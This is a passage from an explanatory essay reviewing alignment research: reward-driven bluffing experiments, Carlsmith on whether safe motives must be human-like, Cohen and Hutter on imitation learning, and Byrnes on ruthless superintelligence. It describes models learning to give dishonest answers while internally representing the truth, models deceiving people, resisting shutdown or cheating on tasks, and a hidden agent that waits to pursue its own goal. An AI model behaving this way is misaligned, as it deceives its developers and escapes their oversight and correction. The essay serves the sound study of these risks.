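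The prediction was largely accurate across two coding models, a set of logic problems and a set of school mathematics problems. Honesty never collapsed in a run with a ratio above 1, although it sometimes fell sharply before recovering. Some models with ratios just below 1 also stayed honest, because practice made their honest attempts succeed more often before bluffing could take over. When Bottman and Oblomkov instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate, so that improving brought no extra reward, every model with a ratio below 1 learned to bluff.

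Increasing the reward for the honest answer helped only up to a point. When the ratio was 3, the two coding models learned to report bugs even in correct programs, and accepted just 45% and 52% of them.

Earlier rewards also affected how honest a model ended up, even when the final reward was the same. On the harder logic problems, one model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15% when it trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start. It stayed at least 67% honest when it first trained with a generous reward for honest answers and then moved to the same ratio.

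In one set of the logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from the network's activations after its honesty had collapsed, so the model had kept the information but learned to contradict it. This supports Byrnes's worry that reward can make what a model says differ from what it represents. But in these experiments the damage depended on what was rewarded. When only answers with a valid proof earned reward, the models solving logic problems stayed at least 90% honest. Few tasks outside logic and mathematics allow such a complete check, and these were small models with only two kinds of answer to choose from.

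### Whether motives need to be human

Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster from more capable models because they think human-like behaviour is a mask over something alien. Carlsmith challenges them on two points in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and says he speaks only for himself.

Carlsmith first argues that the motives may be less alien than they think. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had the concept. A language model learns what helpfulness and honesty mean during pretraining, before developers start rewarding it, so these concepts can shape its motives. He acknowledges that understanding honesty doesn't make a model care about it. But reward can more easily strengthen something the model already represents than create a strange new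 goal from nothing.

He also notes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, their aims have mostly been easy to understand, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. When he wrote, he knew of no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast. This is better evidence against alien motives than evidence of safety, because a model with an understandable aim can still do a lot of damage.

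The reasoning that models write before they answer is sometimes very hard to understand. In transcripts published by OpenAI and the research group Apollo, a model deciding whether to cheat kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". Carlsmith says this gives him the sense of a strange, alien mind, though he thinks it is unclear how to interpret it. This could happen without strange motives. If reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't favour readable reasoning, and the wording can drift unless a penalty keeps it close to human text. Readable reasoning can also mislead. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned ways to game a task more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether the models were thinking about this more or only writing it down more.

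Carlsmith also argues that safety doesn't require human motives. An AI that will reshape the world according to its own values would need almost perfect values. An AI that follows instructions needs only a firm refusal to deceive its developers or seize power, even when either would help it reach a goal. He compares such an AI to a program that sorts photographs. The program may label a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus, a mistake no person would make, and still be reliable enough for ordinary use.

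Such a refusal only has to hold in the situations the AI meets, but some of those will be new and dangerous. Carlsmith assumes that it will generalise to them about as well as good behaviour has so far. He could be wrong if the model behaves well only because it knows that developers are watching, or if it finds a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. Rewarding success makes the second problem worse, because training keeps favouring whatever gets round an obstacle. Carlsmith himself says it would be extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power.

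Human motives wouldn't make a powerful AI safe either. People lie for money, and many seek as much power as they can get. A model that copied human motives perfectly would be motivated to do the same.

### Imitation without reward

If reward is the main danger, a system that only imitates people should be safer. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely bad imitation of a person, and training would have pushed it away from such behaviour.

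Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. In one, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can imitate human planning must contain a planner, and that the planner will discover that taking control is the best way to reach its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan fairly well but a bit lazily, so a planner that searched for the perfect strategy would predict their plans badly. Working out a plan also differs from carrying it out. To predict what a factory owner will email to suppliers, an AI may have to work out which parts the owner needs, but it can do that without ordering any.

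Another argument is that an AI might imitate a story in which a superintelligence conquers the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a person who writes such a story doesn't know how to conquer the world, so an AI that imitates that person won't know either.

A harder case is a hidden agent inside the network that imitates people during training while waiting for a chance to pursue its own goal. Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent's only job in training would be to approve the imitation every time. Something simpler could do that, they argue, so training should replace the agent or put that part of the network to better use. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it partly depends on how future networks are built.

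Their case assumes that the imitation stays good in new situations, where behavioural cloning often fails. It also relies on the fact that nobody has ever controlled humanity, but people have only had human means. An accurate copy of an ambitious person might go much further than the original could, because it could be run as a million copies. Avoiding extinction is also a low standard, since a perfect imitator would still lie about as often as people do.

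The most important limit is that current assistants are not pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation with reinforcement learning, which they consider seriously dangerous when it produces very capable long-term planners. The proof by Cohen and colleagues connects the two. An imitator that wrongly gives a terrible act a probability of 0.1% will rarely carry it out, but training with reward can make the same act common. So a model that developers build from a safe imitator isn't automatically safe.

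Byrnes agrees that imitation is fairly safe, but doubts that it can take AI far enough. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he recognises only two ways for an AI to achieve impressive things: imitating skilled people, or searching for actions that bring about certain outcomes. He expects an AI that does the second to be ruthless by default. For example, a reward meant to teach "it's bad to lie" teaches "it's bad to get caught lying".

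Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position could invent new sciences, as our ancestors did. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks that choice would have to depend on what works, and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries. He concludes that language models will either stay close to imitation and never reach superintelligence, or reach it by becoming ruthless.

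One reader replied that people invent things by pursuing outcomes and yet aren't generally ruthless. If a model could learn from human records how people make discoveries, it might also learn their restraint. Byrnes answered that models can imitate a person as they were before or after a month of studying a new subject, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to other subjects. Experiments could prove this wrong, and he would then lose his main reason for thinking that a model can't have both the ability and the restraint.

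### Children also learn from reward

Children learn from consequences all their lives, and most of them don't become ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolved in people and make human reward depend on more than success. A child who cheats at a board game enjoys winning, but may also feel guilty or be hurt when a friend refuses to play again. A model that cheats on a coding task and passes the tests gets the same score as one that solved it.

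Parents have less control over a child's rewards than developers have over a model's. They can offer praise or take away a toy, but they can't stop the child from wanting friends. This limits the harm that a badly chosen reward can do. If a parent pays for good marks, the child may copy a classmate's homework, but the money competes with the fear of disgrace and perhaps with interest in the subject. A model in training has no competing rewards unless developers add them. The divergence penalty is a poor substitute because it discourages every change from the imitating model, good or bad.

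Reward from other people can also fail when the learner lacks social drives. Byrnes claims that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others only taught them to fake it better. If he is right, praise and punishment work on most children partly because they already care what other people feel. Developers who reward a model for kind replies can't assume that it cares in a similar way, even though it was trained on a lot of text about people who do.

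In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers building such drives into a future AI. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI with the right social motives should be able to as well. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would produce those motives. Human social drives aren't entirely reassuring either, because the same drives that make a child share can also make the child join in when others are laughing at someone. When Byrnes describes how people might react to Ahmed standing alone in an ice cream queue, one feels sorry for him and another decides he is a loser.
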